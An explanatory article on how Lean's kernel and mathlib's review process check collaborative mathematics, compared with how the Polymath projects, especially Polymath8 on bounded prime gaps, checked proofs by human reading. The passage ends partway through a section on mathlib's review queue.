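# Machine-checked proofs as quality control in collaborative mathematics with Lean and mathlib

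## What are Lean, mathlib and a machine-checked proof?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician, or now often an AI system, writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Mathematicians call this formalisation. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's main library, mathlib, is a shared collection of definitions and theorems that hundreds of contributors have built since 2017.

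Checking proofs matters most when people work together. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger normally has to read it line by line or trust the author, and a large project with many newcomers cannot keep doing either for long. With Lean, a computer can check the proof instead, no matter who wrote it. How useful this is depends on exactly what the computer checks, which a very small theorem is enough to show.

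### A statement and its proof

The theorem below adapts an example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of an online textbook for the language.

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact ha
  · apply And.intro
    · exact hb
    · exact ha
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `Prop` is Lean's type of all statements, so `A` and `B` stand for any two statements. `ha` is a proof of `A`, `hb` is a proof of `B`, and `∧` means "and". The statement means that if A and B are true, then "A and B and A" is true. Everything after `:=` is the proof. A different proof would leave the theorem unchanged, and anyone who uses `sandwich` later needs only its statement and the fact that some proof exists.

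Beginners confuse stating a claim in Lean with proving it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce a formal proof, warns that Lean lets a user define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5. The file compiles because a false statement can still be well-formed, but Lean will not accept a proof of it.

### From tactics to the kernel

The indented lines are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build a proof. The proof starts with one goal, `A ∧ B ∧ A`. A proof of "X and Y" consists of a proof of X and a proof of Y, so the tactic `apply And.intro` splits the goal into `A` and `B ∧ A`. The line `exact ha` proves `A` using `ha`, the proof of `A` that is already available. The remaining lines split `B ∧ A` in the same way and prove both halves. While the author types, the editor displays the goals that remain to be proved.

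A part of Lean called the elaborator runs these commands. Its general job is to translate the terse text that people write into a much simpler core language, with every omitted detail filled in. For `sandwich` the result is a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof:

```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

The proof term is a recipe that takes two statements, A and B, with a proof of each, and pairs the proof of A with another pair, which holds the proof of B and the proof of A again. A shorter list of tactics for the same theorem produces exactly the same term, so the term doesn't record which tactics the author used.

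The term then goes to the kernel, the small program that checks it. The kernel follows the rules of type theory, a foundation for mathematics that Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 in response to the paradoxes of early set theory. In type theory, every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type `Nat`, for natural number. Lean treats statements as types too, and the proofs of a statement are the expressions of that type, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the type its author gave it.

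For `sandwich`, the kernel works outwards from the innermost parts. `hb` proves `B` and `ha` proves `A`, so the inner pair proves `B ∧ A`. The outer pair adds `ha` in front and so proves `A ∧ B ∧ A`. The kernel compares this computed type with the declared one, ignoring differences that disappear when it unfolds definitions and carries out calculations. Here the types agree, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had produced `⟨hb, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩` instead, the computed type would have been `B ∧ B ∧ A`, and the kernel would have rejected the term.

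This is why nobody has to trust the tactics, or the elaborator's handling of a proof. Finding a proof and checking one are different jobs, much as finding the factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them together is easy. Many tactics do far more than the ones above. They simplify formulas, solve whole classes of equations or search for a proof unaided, and any user can write new ones. A bug in a tactic may waste the author's time, but it cannot accidentally get an invalid proof accepted, because the tactic has to produce a complete term and the kernel checks that term regardless of where it came from. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion.

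*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checker, gives the example of Aesop, a popular tool that searches for proofs. Aesop's source code contains a definition that the kernel would reject because it breaks Lean's logical rules. The developers marked the definition as unsafe, which bars it from appearing in any proof. Users can therefore still verify every proof Aesop finds without verifying Aesop itself. The same reasoning applies to proofs written by amateurs or language models.

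The elaborator translates statements as well as proofs, so if it garbled a statement, the kernel would correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. Böving (2025), answering a question on the Lean community's chat forum, thought such an accident extremely unlikely, because the garbled statement would still have to be well-formed and the author's planned proof would still have to prove it. That seems right for honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring about deliberate tricks, since a tactic is a program and a malicious one could tamper with other parts of Lean. The kernel can also have soundness bugs, which let through a proof of a false statement. Independent checkers, which are separately written programs that recheck proofs exported from Lean, exist to guard against both tampering and kernel bugs.

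### Gaps and added assumptions

Sometimes an author wants to move on before a proof is finished. Lean has a placeholder for this, `sorry`:

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  sorry

#print axioms sandwich
-- 'sandwich' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, so other people can use it while somebody else looks for the proof. Shared projects rely on this. `sorry` uses an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything, so finished work should not use it. The last command in the example lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and for the complete version of `sandwich` it reports none.

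The command is useful in a library because it follows the whole chain of dependencies. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor marks a theorem as successful with two blue ticks if its own proof is complete, even if that proof cites a lemma containing `sorry`. The list of axioms reveals the gap no matter how far down the chain it is.

Users can also declare axioms of their own, and this is more dangerous than an honest gap:

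```
axiom shortcut (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B ∧ A

theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A :=
  shortcut A B

#print axioms sandwich
-- 'sandwich' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The new axiom asserts that "A and B and A" holds for any two statements, true or false. If A is the statement 2 = 5, `shortcut` proves that 2 = 5. Yet Lean raises no error, and the theorem the axiom was used to "prove" happens to be true. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent. It can only record which proofs rely on the axiom, and a person then has to read the list and object.

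Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a typical theorem in mathlib depends on some or all of them:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation sorts objects into classes, related objects land in the same class. If the relation is "leaves the same remainder on division by 7", then 4 and 11 give one and the same class.
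- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a collection is not empty, one may take an element of it, even with no rule for picking one.

Together they also yield the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, as Lean's *Axioms and Computation* describes. None of this would surprise a working mathematician. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that showed how to translate one version of the underlying type theory into standard set theory with some very large infinite sets added, and how to translate set theory back into type theory. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in a mild extension of the set theory that mathematicians already use.

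The Lean community's checklist allows only these three axioms. It also calls for a complete project that records the exact versions of Lean and mathlib, because both change so quickly that a standalone file may compile only on its author's computer. Another item is whether the build includes the file that contains the main theorem, since Lean can't find mistakes in a file it never opens.

### The library

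Very few theorems stand alone like `sandwich`. A proof about prime numbers or curved surfaces draws on thousands of earlier definitions and lemmas, and mathlib lets people cite these instead of building them again. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) dates mathlib's origin to the summer of 2017, when much of Lean's built-in library moved into a separate repository. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project at first. Within about two years, mathlib had grown from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code, with contributions from 73 people.

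All of that was in Lean 3. Its successor, Lean 4, is a new implementation, written largely in Lean itself. It could not read the old files unchanged, so the community had to translate the whole library, and finished in 2023. The library still needed work after that. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how a way of organising algebraic structures that had suited Lean 3 slowed Lean 4's searches, so contributors took some of these structures apart and rebuilt them. A formal library needs this kind of upkeep even when, as here, every theorem involved is already correct.

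At the end of 2021, mathlib had about 73,000 theorems and 209 contributors, according to the Lean community's retrospective, *2021*. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions (many of these entries were generated automatically) and 770 contributors by August 2026. Hales gives similar figures for October 2026 and puts the library's length at 2.5 million lines. Line counts may overstate how much the library contains. When van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that mathlib had passed two million lines, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of them were blank.

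The library is deliberately built as a single whole. Rothgang explains that any part of mathematics may prove useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to fit together. As a result, 770 people are in effect editing one document, and a change to a basic definition can disrupt work in fields that the person making it has never studied.

A contributor who wants to add or alter something in mathlib opens a pull request, a practice borrowed from the software industry. A pull request is a proposed change that others can read and comment on before anyone accepts it. Since early 2019, each accepted pull request has entered mathlib as one recorded step, so readers can trace a definition back to the discussion that preceded it.

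Every pull request also triggers continuous integration, in which servers build the library with the proposed change, check the affected proofs with the kernel and run linters, programs that flag code likely to cause trouble. If changing a definition breaks a proof in another file, the build fails and the author can see where.

Lean can therefore check whether the proofs in a pull request are valid before a person looks at it. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the contributor intended and whether the theorem belongs in the library. Mathlib has 60 reviewers for this, 28 of whom are maintainers with authority to accept a change. For example, the kernel would accept the theorem `sandwich`, which depends on no axioms, but only a person would reject it as useless because `And.intro` already does everything it does.

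## How did Polymath projects check proofs by reading?

The Polymath projects, which began in 2009, were open collaborations on research problems. Anyone could post an idea on a blog, and the other participants read it and looked for mistakes. They had to judge for themselves whether a proof was valid, which a mathlib reviewer can leave to Lean. Several projects ended in published theorems, and because most of the discussion was public, anyone can still see who did the checking and how much work it took.

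### Short comments and a few moderators

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, announced the experiment on his blog on 27 January 2009. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen described it later that year in a *Nature* article, whose opening appears in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). Large collaborations already existed for work that splits into many separate pieces, such as searching for big primes on thousands of idle computers. Nielsen reported at the time, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, that Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could also solve a problem that doesn't split up so naturally.

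Gowers asked for short, clear comments that each held a single idea, and said that half-formed ideas were welcome. Participants were to put off technical work until they clearly needed it. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, an article about the project, gives the rule of thumb that they should avoid any comment they needed paper to work out. Such comments are quick to check, and if one is wrong, another participant can explain why in a line or two, with little work lost.

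Keeping track of what the group had established was harder. Under the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, participants posted ideas in a research thread and put finished arguments, notation and references on a wiki that any registered user could edit. Moderators and other active participants posted regular summaries in a separate discussion thread for people who couldn't keep up. Anyone who planned to work alone for a long time was supposed to tell the others. When a thread reached roughly 100 comments, the host usually opened a new one with a summary of progress so far. These summaries gave the hosts considerable influence, since a newcomer would naturally start from the latest one instead of the hundreds of earlier comments.

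Readers could also flag errors by voting on the blog's comments. A thumbs-down was supposed to mean that a comment needed work, but people also used it for comments they disliked. A commenter called Richard pointed out that six votes meant little if nobody knew whether 150 people had read the comment. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who helped to run the projects, later replaced the thumbs with a tick and a cross, which made the meaning of a vote clearer but still didn't show how many people had read the comment.

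### Polymath1

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem as the first problem. One can picture it as tic-tac-toe on a board with many dimensions. With enough dimensions, any player who occupies a fixed share of the squares, even one per cent, must have a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it was difficult and used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted an elementary proof of a special case.

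The first replies arrived on 1 February from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi, an Arizona high-school teacher called Jason Dyer, and Tao. Gowers and Nielsen counted 800 substantive comments and 170,000 words, according to the Mathematical Association of America's news page (MAA, 2009). The comments came from 27 people over 37 days, according to a passage by Nielsen in *Hack Away at the Edges*. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) counted every post up to early July and found 1,867 from 118 people.

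Gowers declared victory after about six weeks, but the group had only a convincing outline. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project, reports that writing it up took closer to six months. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) attributed the delay to the argument being scattered over hundreds of comments. Somebody had to find the pieces, put them in order and fill the gaps between them, and this work checked the argument a second time, much more strictly.

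*The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011), the first detailed study of Polymath1, found that a small share of the users wrote most of the content, although almost everyone contributed something influential. It also found that leadership mattered. Gowers had set the problem and the rules, and he and Tao wrote the posts on particular parts of the proof that everyone else commented on. In a passage that Nielsen discussed, Gowers conceded that the project was larger than most mathematical collaborations but "could not really be described as massive". The project was open to strangers, but Gowers wrote, in a remark that appears in the blog post *Polymath* (2009), that the contributors had settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

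Later projects followed the same pattern. Gargiulo and colleagues studied five that led to publications, with between 57 and 199 contributors each. The most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts in four of them, and the most active fifth did so in Polymath4. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared Polymath with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and found that activity was more concentrated in the research projects. Since the format was the same, the difficulty of the mathematics probably explains the difference.

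Occasional contributors still mattered. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active members posted more when more occasional contributors were around, and that a single comment from an outsider could send the work in a new direction. The first finding is a correlation, and an exciting problem might well attract outsiders and energise the regulars at the same time. The researchers also found that active and occasional members each replied within their own group more often than chance would predict. Replying to a comment isn't the same as checking it, but this suggests that the strongest readers gave strangers less attention.

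### Polymath8

Polymath8 was a harder test of checking proofs by reading, because it started from a difficult new paper of more than fifty pages. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had previously proved any finite bound without assuming an unproved conjecture. The twin prime conjecture, if true, would lower the bound to 2. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest bound his method could give, and other mathematicians began to lower it within about a week. In June they turned this work into a Polymath project to understand Zhang's argument and improve the bound.

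The proof uses lists of whole numbers called admissible tuples. For example, adding a number n to each entry of the list (0, 2, 6) gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, which are the primes 5, 7 and 11 when n is 5. The list (0, 2, 4) is much less useful, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. A list is admissible if there is no prime that divides at least one of the sums for every n. Zhang proved that for any admissible list of 3,500,000 numbers, infinitely many values of n make at least two of the sums prime. These primes can't be further apart than the first and last entries of the list, and Zhang had a list that spanned 70,000,000.

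To lower the bound, participants could look for a narrower list of the same length or prove that a shorter list was enough. By the middle of June they had formed five loose groups. Two worked on Zhang's estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, a third combined these estimates, a fourth turned the result into a list length, and a fifth searched for the narrowest list of that length. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line, and the groups produced new bounds almost daily for several weeks. Polymath8 had moved some way from the original plan, since the Polymath guidelines had been meant to encourage a rapid exchange of informal ideas "rather than parallelisation of sub-tasks", according to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013).

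People had to check the estimates by reading them, but a short program can test whether a list is admissible. The project set up a database of the narrowest known list for every length up to 5,000, and someone with no background in this part of number theory could submit a narrower one.

Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes*, the project's wiki page, shows how the participants kept track of this reading. Each new value appears with a name next to it. A question mark meant that the value was unconfirmed or conditional, and a double question mark meant that it was the theoretical limit of a method and nobody was claiming it as a record. Participants crossed out values that relied on a retracted calculation and used bold for the best bound in which they had high confidence. Some entries from the summer of 2013 give an idea of how this went:

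| Date | Entry | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | List length 34,429? | The calculation ignored an error term. Participants then confirmed that the error was small enough. |
| 10 June | List length 23,283? | Participants found a problem in the calculation the next day. By 12 June they had an argument that avoided it and gave 22,949. |
| 15 June | An estimate by Tao, with a question mark | The same estimate appeared on 16 June without the question mark, next to the name v08ltu. |
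| 18 June | List lengths 5,454? and 5,453? | Typos in a formula put both values in doubt. Other improvements made up for the loss. |
| 5 July | Another estimate by Tao | The wiki recorded the calculations as confirmed on 20 July. |

A participant with the screen name "v08ltu" had apparently checked Tao's calculation. Tao has a Fields Medal, but his calculation was marked with a question mark like everyone else's. He also wrote simple code to verify other people's numerical results.

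The participants also found mistakes in preprints. In early June the number theorist János Pintz released a paper that tightened the constants in Zhang's argument. The Polymath readers went through it in a day or two and found two problems. An exponent that should have been −5a/2 appeared as 3a/2, which affected the numbers in the rest of the paper, and another step relied on a seemingly unjustified estimate from an earlier paper. The readers retracted many of the values they had based on the preprint and confirmed a new set by 8 June. Pintz corrected both problems in later versions. The wiki also lists ten corrections to Zhang's paper, most of them misprints.

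The participants made plenty of mistakes. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest, posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. He was also one of the most useful checkers. In Polymath's retrospective, he describes himself as a slow reader who prefers to check every line, and says this let him serve as "an early referee for the project".

By the end of July the list length was down to 632, and the bound eventually settled at 4,680. The participants then collected arguments from more than a dozen blog posts into a 163-page paper. By 21 October they had proofread every section behind the main bounds at least twice. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, meant to review the draft quickly but ended up checking all of it line by line and recalculating every numerical constant without copying and pasting. He found one minor mathematical mistake, which didn't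 affect any of the numbers. The journal's referees then found a few more similar mistakes. Kowalski thought this showed how hard it is to make a long argument completely rigorous. The mistakes also suggest that the reading had worked well, because they were small even after months of rapid work by a loosely organised group.

While the group was finishing the paper, James Maynard found a simpler method that lowered the bound to 600. He then joined the group for a second phase, which reduced the bound to 246 in 2014.

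### Why it worked, and where it stopped scaling

Polymath8 had advantages that another project might lack. Its participants were all working on one argument, so an expert who had read Zhang's paper could judge most of what came in. The bound gave everyone a simple measure of progress. When someone improved one part of the argument, the people who needed that improvement for the next part quickly noticed.

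Concern for their reputations also gave participants a good reason to check their work before posting it, since the comments were public and permanent. Several said in the retrospective that this worried them. Philippe Michel, who worked with Kowalski on some of the estimates, described a "vertiginous feeling" that any mathematician in the world might see a mistake. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, that they were impressed by his bravery in taking part. The same worry may keep others from posting at all. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the project, suspected that many students had stayed quiet as he had.

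The Polymath format could also help reject a proof. When Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P ≠ NP, an informal group used the Polymath wiki to check it and reached a strong consensus that its errors were unlikely to be fixable.

All of this took up the time of a few people. Polymath8 had perhaps a dozen or two active participants, who at its peak produced about fifty comments a day. Tao wrote that the first phase alone had taken several months of his time. Gowers recalled in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that even in Polymath1 the comments had sometimes come too fast to follow. Additional contributors would have written more material to read, but might not have been able to help read it.

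Splitting up the work helped with the volume, but it created a problem because, as Tao noted, nobody had to absorb the whole 163-page argument during the research. Wouter Castryck, who had searched for narrow lists, admitted that he never understood every detail, which he found "somewhat uncomfortable" for a coauthor. Kowalski warned that a paper of similar length without a strong leader like Tao might face serious doubts about its correctness if its coauthors wrote their sections independently and did not fully master the rest. Polymath8 could manage this risk because Kowalski himself was willing to read everything.

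The founders of the Equational Theories Project, a 2024 collaboration on about 22 million small algebra questions, decided that they could not rely on human readers to check proofs. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Equational Theories Project* that Polymath needed human moderators to review and integrate contributions, and that this "clearly would not scale" to so many statements. Nobody tested the claim, but a rough calculation supports it. At Polymath8's peak rate of fifty comments a day, posting one comment on each question would take about 1,200 years. Many of the answers follow from others, so human readers could have skipped most of them, but they would still have had to trust the programs that generated the answers they skipped. The project instead required contributors to submit their proofs in Lean.

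### What the readers learned

A defender of the Polymath approach could reply that reading also had purposes other than catching errors. Understanding Zhang's proof was one of Polymath8's two stated aims, and many people came to understand it better. Castryck found learning about the other parts of the proof the most enriching part of the project. David Roberts, who works in a distant area of mathematics, had got nowhere with Zhang's preprint but could follow the ideas once Tao and others explained them on the blog. He showed some of the comments to first-year students. Gibson and his classmates started a weekly seminar.

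The reading also improved the mathematics. Harcos got ideas for strengthening an argument while checking it. Another participant recognised that a formula the group had just worked out was already in an earlier paper. A kernel would have accepted the formula without flagging the duplication, since the formula was correct.

These accounts come from people who enjoyed the project enough to write about it, so they can't show how much was learned by most readers, who didn't. Still, the benefits they describe are real, and a project that accepts proofs nobody has read will have to provide those benefits in some other way. This is a good reason to keep people reading and explaining proofs, but a weaker reason to make them responsible for catching every wrong exponent, which took Harcos and Kowalski a great deal of time.

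### Polymath by 2026

Polymath never became a normal way to do mathematics. Gargiulo and colleagues counted 15 further projects after the first, only a few of which led to a publication. Others started well but stalled when they ran into obstacles and people lost interest. Tao said in 2014 that the approach "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer", according to *Strength in numbers*. Credit was one difficulty, because the papers appeared under the collective pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath. Both Maynard and Pace Nielsen warned that hiring or tenure committees might give junior mathematicians little recognition for contributing.

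Large formalisation projects kept parts of the Polymath format. Slides from September 2025 by Bolan and colleagues describe the approach that had become standard. Participants divide up the work and discuss it in an open forum, and members of the public can contribute. The proofs go into a shared code repository, where Lean checks them, alongside a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the main proof into small linked statements. Most such projects formalise theorems that mathematicians have already proved on paper. The Equational Theories Project was one of the few to use Lean for new results from the start.

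Polymath8's bound of 246 stood for twelve years. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* records five papers that improved on it between 30 August and 3 September 2026. Julia Stadlmann reached 240 with no disclosed use of AI. The lowest bound, 186, came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda both checked its proof, which assumes two established estimates from number theory and some numerical bounds that other software had checked. A team using an AI system called AxiomProver reached 212, also with a proof in Lean. That proof assumes its estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, the kind of mathematics that Polymath8's participants spent the summer of 2013 reading line by line.

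## What do mathlib's maintainers review when a machine checks the proofs?

Mathlib's reviewers judge whether other people will be able to use the new code and build on it. They can leave it to Lean to check that each step of an argument is right, which is mostly what Polymath8's readers had to do. Reviewing takes mathematical judgement and a good knowledge of the library, and by 2026 mathlib was growing more slowly than it could have because too few people had the time and experience to do it.

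### One pull request

Mitchell Horner's pull request 28685 adds a version of the Erdős–Stone theorem, a result about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. In one case, if every point in a very large graph has edges to slightly more than half of the points, the graph must contain three groups of, for example, a hundred points each, with an edge between every two points in different groups.

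Horner had done the preparatory work in seven earlier pull requests, so this one added only 323 lines. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* recommends working in small pieces. They are easier to review, and a newcomer wastes less effort if the first piece needs a different approach.

Alongside the usual build and linters, a program uses the changed files to label the pull request by area of mathematics, in this case `t-combinatorics`. Another program, still experimental in 2025, compares the label with reviewers' listed interests and suggests someone who has time. Horner's pull request went to Bhavik Mehta. A bot also posts a summary that includes any lemmas the author has renamed. The author writes the description, which must disclose any use of AI.

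Then people read the code, and anyone may comment. A reviewer who wants changes adds the label "awaiting-author". The author makes the changes and removes the label, which puts the pull request back in the review queue.

Horner's pull request had spent 69 days in review by 13 May 2026, according to the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue*, and had 19 comments, some of them from bots. Mehta, Yaël Dillies and Robin Carlier had taken part. The pull request had the label "maintainer-merge", which meant that a reviewer considered it ready and it was waiting for a maintainer. Reviewers add this label by commenting "maintainer merge", which also alerts the maintainers on the community's chat forum. Baanen and colleagues point out that the arrangement resembles a journal, with reviewers as referees and maintainers as editors.

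A maintainer can ask for more changes or approve the pull request. One pull request, about the hyperreals (a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers), had been approved in March 2026 after 25 days in review. The Lean community's *Maintainers page* shows it with the label "ready-to-merge", which hands it to a bot called bors.

Bors builds everything once more, because mathlib may have changed since the author's last build. Suppose one contributor renames a lemma while another writes a proof that uses the old name. Each change builds on its own, but together they fail. Bors therefore combines approved pull requests with the current version of mathlib and merges them only if the result builds. Mathlib's previous bot built them one at a time, so the wait grew with the length of the queue, but Bors builds them in batches.

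An author who adds code after approval normally needs new approval, which makes it harder to get harmless code approved and then swap it for something else. A maintainer can also delegate the last step, trusting the author to make a few final changes and then start bors. Rothgang lists catching malicious code as one purpose of review, along with quality control, teaching and making sure that more than one person understands each part of the library.

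### A definition that compiles

Suppose a contributor wants to measure how far apart two natural numbers are and submits this:

```
def gap (a b : ℕ) : ℕ := a - b

theorem gap_self (a : ℕ) : gap a a = 0 := by
  simp [gap]

theorem gap_triangle (a b c : ℕ) :
    gap a c ≤ gap a b + gap b c := by
  unfold gap
  omega
```

Lean accepts all of it. The two theorems state properties one would expect of a distance. Every number is at distance 0 from itself, and going from `a` to `c` through `b` is never shorter than going directly. `gap 10 3` is 7, as it should be, but `gap 3 10` is 0, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. A Lean function has to return a value of the declared type for every input, and −7 is not a natural number.

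The kernel accepts `gap` because nothing here is false. But the name is misleading, and someone who relies on it could write a statement that doesn't mean what they intend. For example, they might state the twin prime conjecture as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes p < q with `gap p q ≤ 2`". The gap is 0 for every such pair, so a beginner could prove this from the fact that there are infinitely many primes.

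A reviewer would probably spot the problem in seconds. One repair is to subtract the numbers as integers and take the absolute value. A better one is to delete `gap` and use mathlib's existing `dist` function, which works for natural numbers and many other kinds of object and already has hundreds of lemmas that apply to it.

This mistake is common enough that mathlib's developers have written a prototype linter for it, called papercut, which flags subtraction of natural numbers unless a suitable assumption about the numbers is available. It can only warn, because the author sometimes wants subtraction to stop at zero, as when calculating how many eggs to buy for someone who needs 3 and has 10.

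Mathlib also uses "junk values" like this 0 deliberately. It defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. Partly because of this convention, a theorem about integrals that Rothgang shows needs fewer assumptions than usual, so people who apply it have less to prove. But everyone who reads a statement has to know the convention, so a reviewer has to decide whether a particular junk value saves more trouble than it causes.

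### Generality, duplication and names

SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, plans a 2027 programme on formal definitions and lists three requirements for them. A definition has to be mathematically correct, which human experts must check. It should also be easy to use and have the right level of generality.

Mathlib's maintainers usually prefer more general statements. For instance, mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space. In a vector space, one can add vectors and multiply them by numbers from a system that allows division, such as the real numbers. Mathlib uses modules, which follow the same rules but also allow systems without division, such as the integers. A theorem about modules therefore also applies to vector spaces, so nobody has to prove it twice. When a lemma is stated for vector spaces, a reviewer will ask whether its proof uses division.

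Joseph Myers faced a similar choice in a pull request about tilings, which was in the queue in May 2026. He represented a tiling as an indexed family, roughly a labelled list of tiles. An indexed family can include the same tile more than once, which a set can't, and mathematicians also study tilings that cover the plane several times over. The simpler definition, a set of tiles, would also have compiled, but anyone who later wanted to work on multiple coverings would have had to start again or rewrite everything that depended on it.

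Generality also has drawbacks. Rothgang says mathlib's definition of a manifold, a curved space such as the surface of a sphere, is more general than any textbook's. A geometer may not recognise it at first. Rothgang also lists accessibility for non-experts among mathlib's values, and reviewers have to weigh it against generality.

Duplicates don't affect the kernel's proof checking, but they make the library harder for people to use. If mathlib had two definitions of the same idea, a theorem about one would not apply to the other until someone proved them equivalent. Duplicates are hard to find because the older version is often more general and looks quite different. An experienced reviewer may remember that a new lemma about graphs is a special case of an existing one about relations.

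Names matter because people have to find a lemma before they can use it. Mathlib uses the name `zero_add` for the fact that 0 + x = x, so a user can guess that `add_zero` is the name for x + 0 = x. The naming rules become less obvious as statements get longer. In one pull request in the May 2026 queue, the contributor samueloettl had added 22 lines about averages and asked in the description whether the names were right. The pull request had 26 comments and had spent 77 days in review.

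A lemma also needs to be in a sensible file. When Baanen and colleagues described the system in 2025, Lean had to finish checking everything a file imports before it could compile that file. One lemma in the wrong file could therefore force Lean to check an advanced part of the library before a basic one, and to recompile the basic part whenever the advanced part changed.

### What linters catch

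Linters deal with the problems that a program can recognise. In 2025, mathlib defined 26 syntax linters and used 10 more from other packages that it depends on. These examine each command and warn the author immediately. A further 17 environment linters run once over the finished library, which suits checks that depend on how its parts fit together. Some examples:

| What the linter flags | Why it matters |
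|---|---|
| An assumption that the proof never uses | The theorem may hold more generally than the author thought. |
| A lemma name that repeats a prefix, such as `list.list.reverse` | The author probably pasted a full name into a section that already adds the prefix. |
| A `section` command with no matching `end` | Assumptions can carry over into later statements and change their meaning. |
| A higher time limit for a whole file | One slow proof may need it, but a whole file suggests a deeper problem. |
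| An import from an unexpected area of mathlib | The author may have made one field depend on another by accident. |

Other linters protect proofs from future changes. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using thousands of lemmas, so its result can change whenever someone adds a lemma. The tactic `rw` replaces one specific expression and fails if that expression is missing. A proof that uses `simp` and then `rw` may therefore break when someone adds a lemma in another file. The flexible linter tracks each goal through a proof and warns about this combination.

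In mathlib, contributors can mark a lemma for `simp` to use automatically. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes how some of these lemmas can never take effect. Suppose a lemma rewrites f(0 + x) as g(x). `simp` works from the inside out, so it turns 0 + x into x before it reaches f, and the lemma no longer matches. The first version of a linter for this problem found more than a hundred such lemmas in mathlib. Lean had accepted all their proofs, and reviewers had missed the problem.

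Reading more carefully would hardly have helped reviewers, because whether `simp` will ever use a lemma depends on all the other lemmas available to it. The style linters save reviewers from commenting on spacing and line length, but none of these programs can assess whether anyone will want the theorem.

### The cost to later users

Each new definition adds to the work Lean does whenever it builds mathlib, and widely used features add the most. For instance, when an expression has the wrong type, Lean searches for a rule that converts it to the right one. If a conversion rule is badly written, Lean may try it in every such search, even in unrelated areas of mathematics. Baanen and colleagues report that reorganising one group of structures reduced the work of building the library by 19%. A bot posts a message on the chat forum when a change alters a performance measurement by 5% or more.

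Software developers use the term "technical debt", which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for shortcuts that make later work harder. Mathlib took on a great deal of it during the move to Lean 4. Contributors translated about a million lines in ten months, and when a faithful translation wasn't possible, they left a "porting note" describing the problem and a workaround. There were well over 5,000 notes by the summer of 2023 and about 1,500 in 2025, after three contributors had dealt with more than two thirds of them in a few months.

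The community posts a weekly count of such notes and other known technical debt, and the bot's summary on each pull request shows whether the change would add any. People tend to work on whatever the report counts, so the community also has a discussion thread for problems harder to measure, such as folders that no longer make sense or unwritten policies.

Many large formalisation projects keep their own code and import mathlib, so renaming a lemma, even to something better, could break proofs in projects that the contributor has never heard of. The old name therefore keeps working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. A reviewer has to check that the contributor has set this up and decide whether the better name is worth the trouble.

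### The review queue

mathlib had 1,065 open pull requests in September 2024 and about 1,500 by the time Baanen and colleagues wrote in 2025. Many of these weren't waiting for a reviewer. Some needed changes from the author, for example, and others depended on another pull request. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for October 2025 to September 2026, puts the review backlog at about 300 and the median wait at around two weeks.

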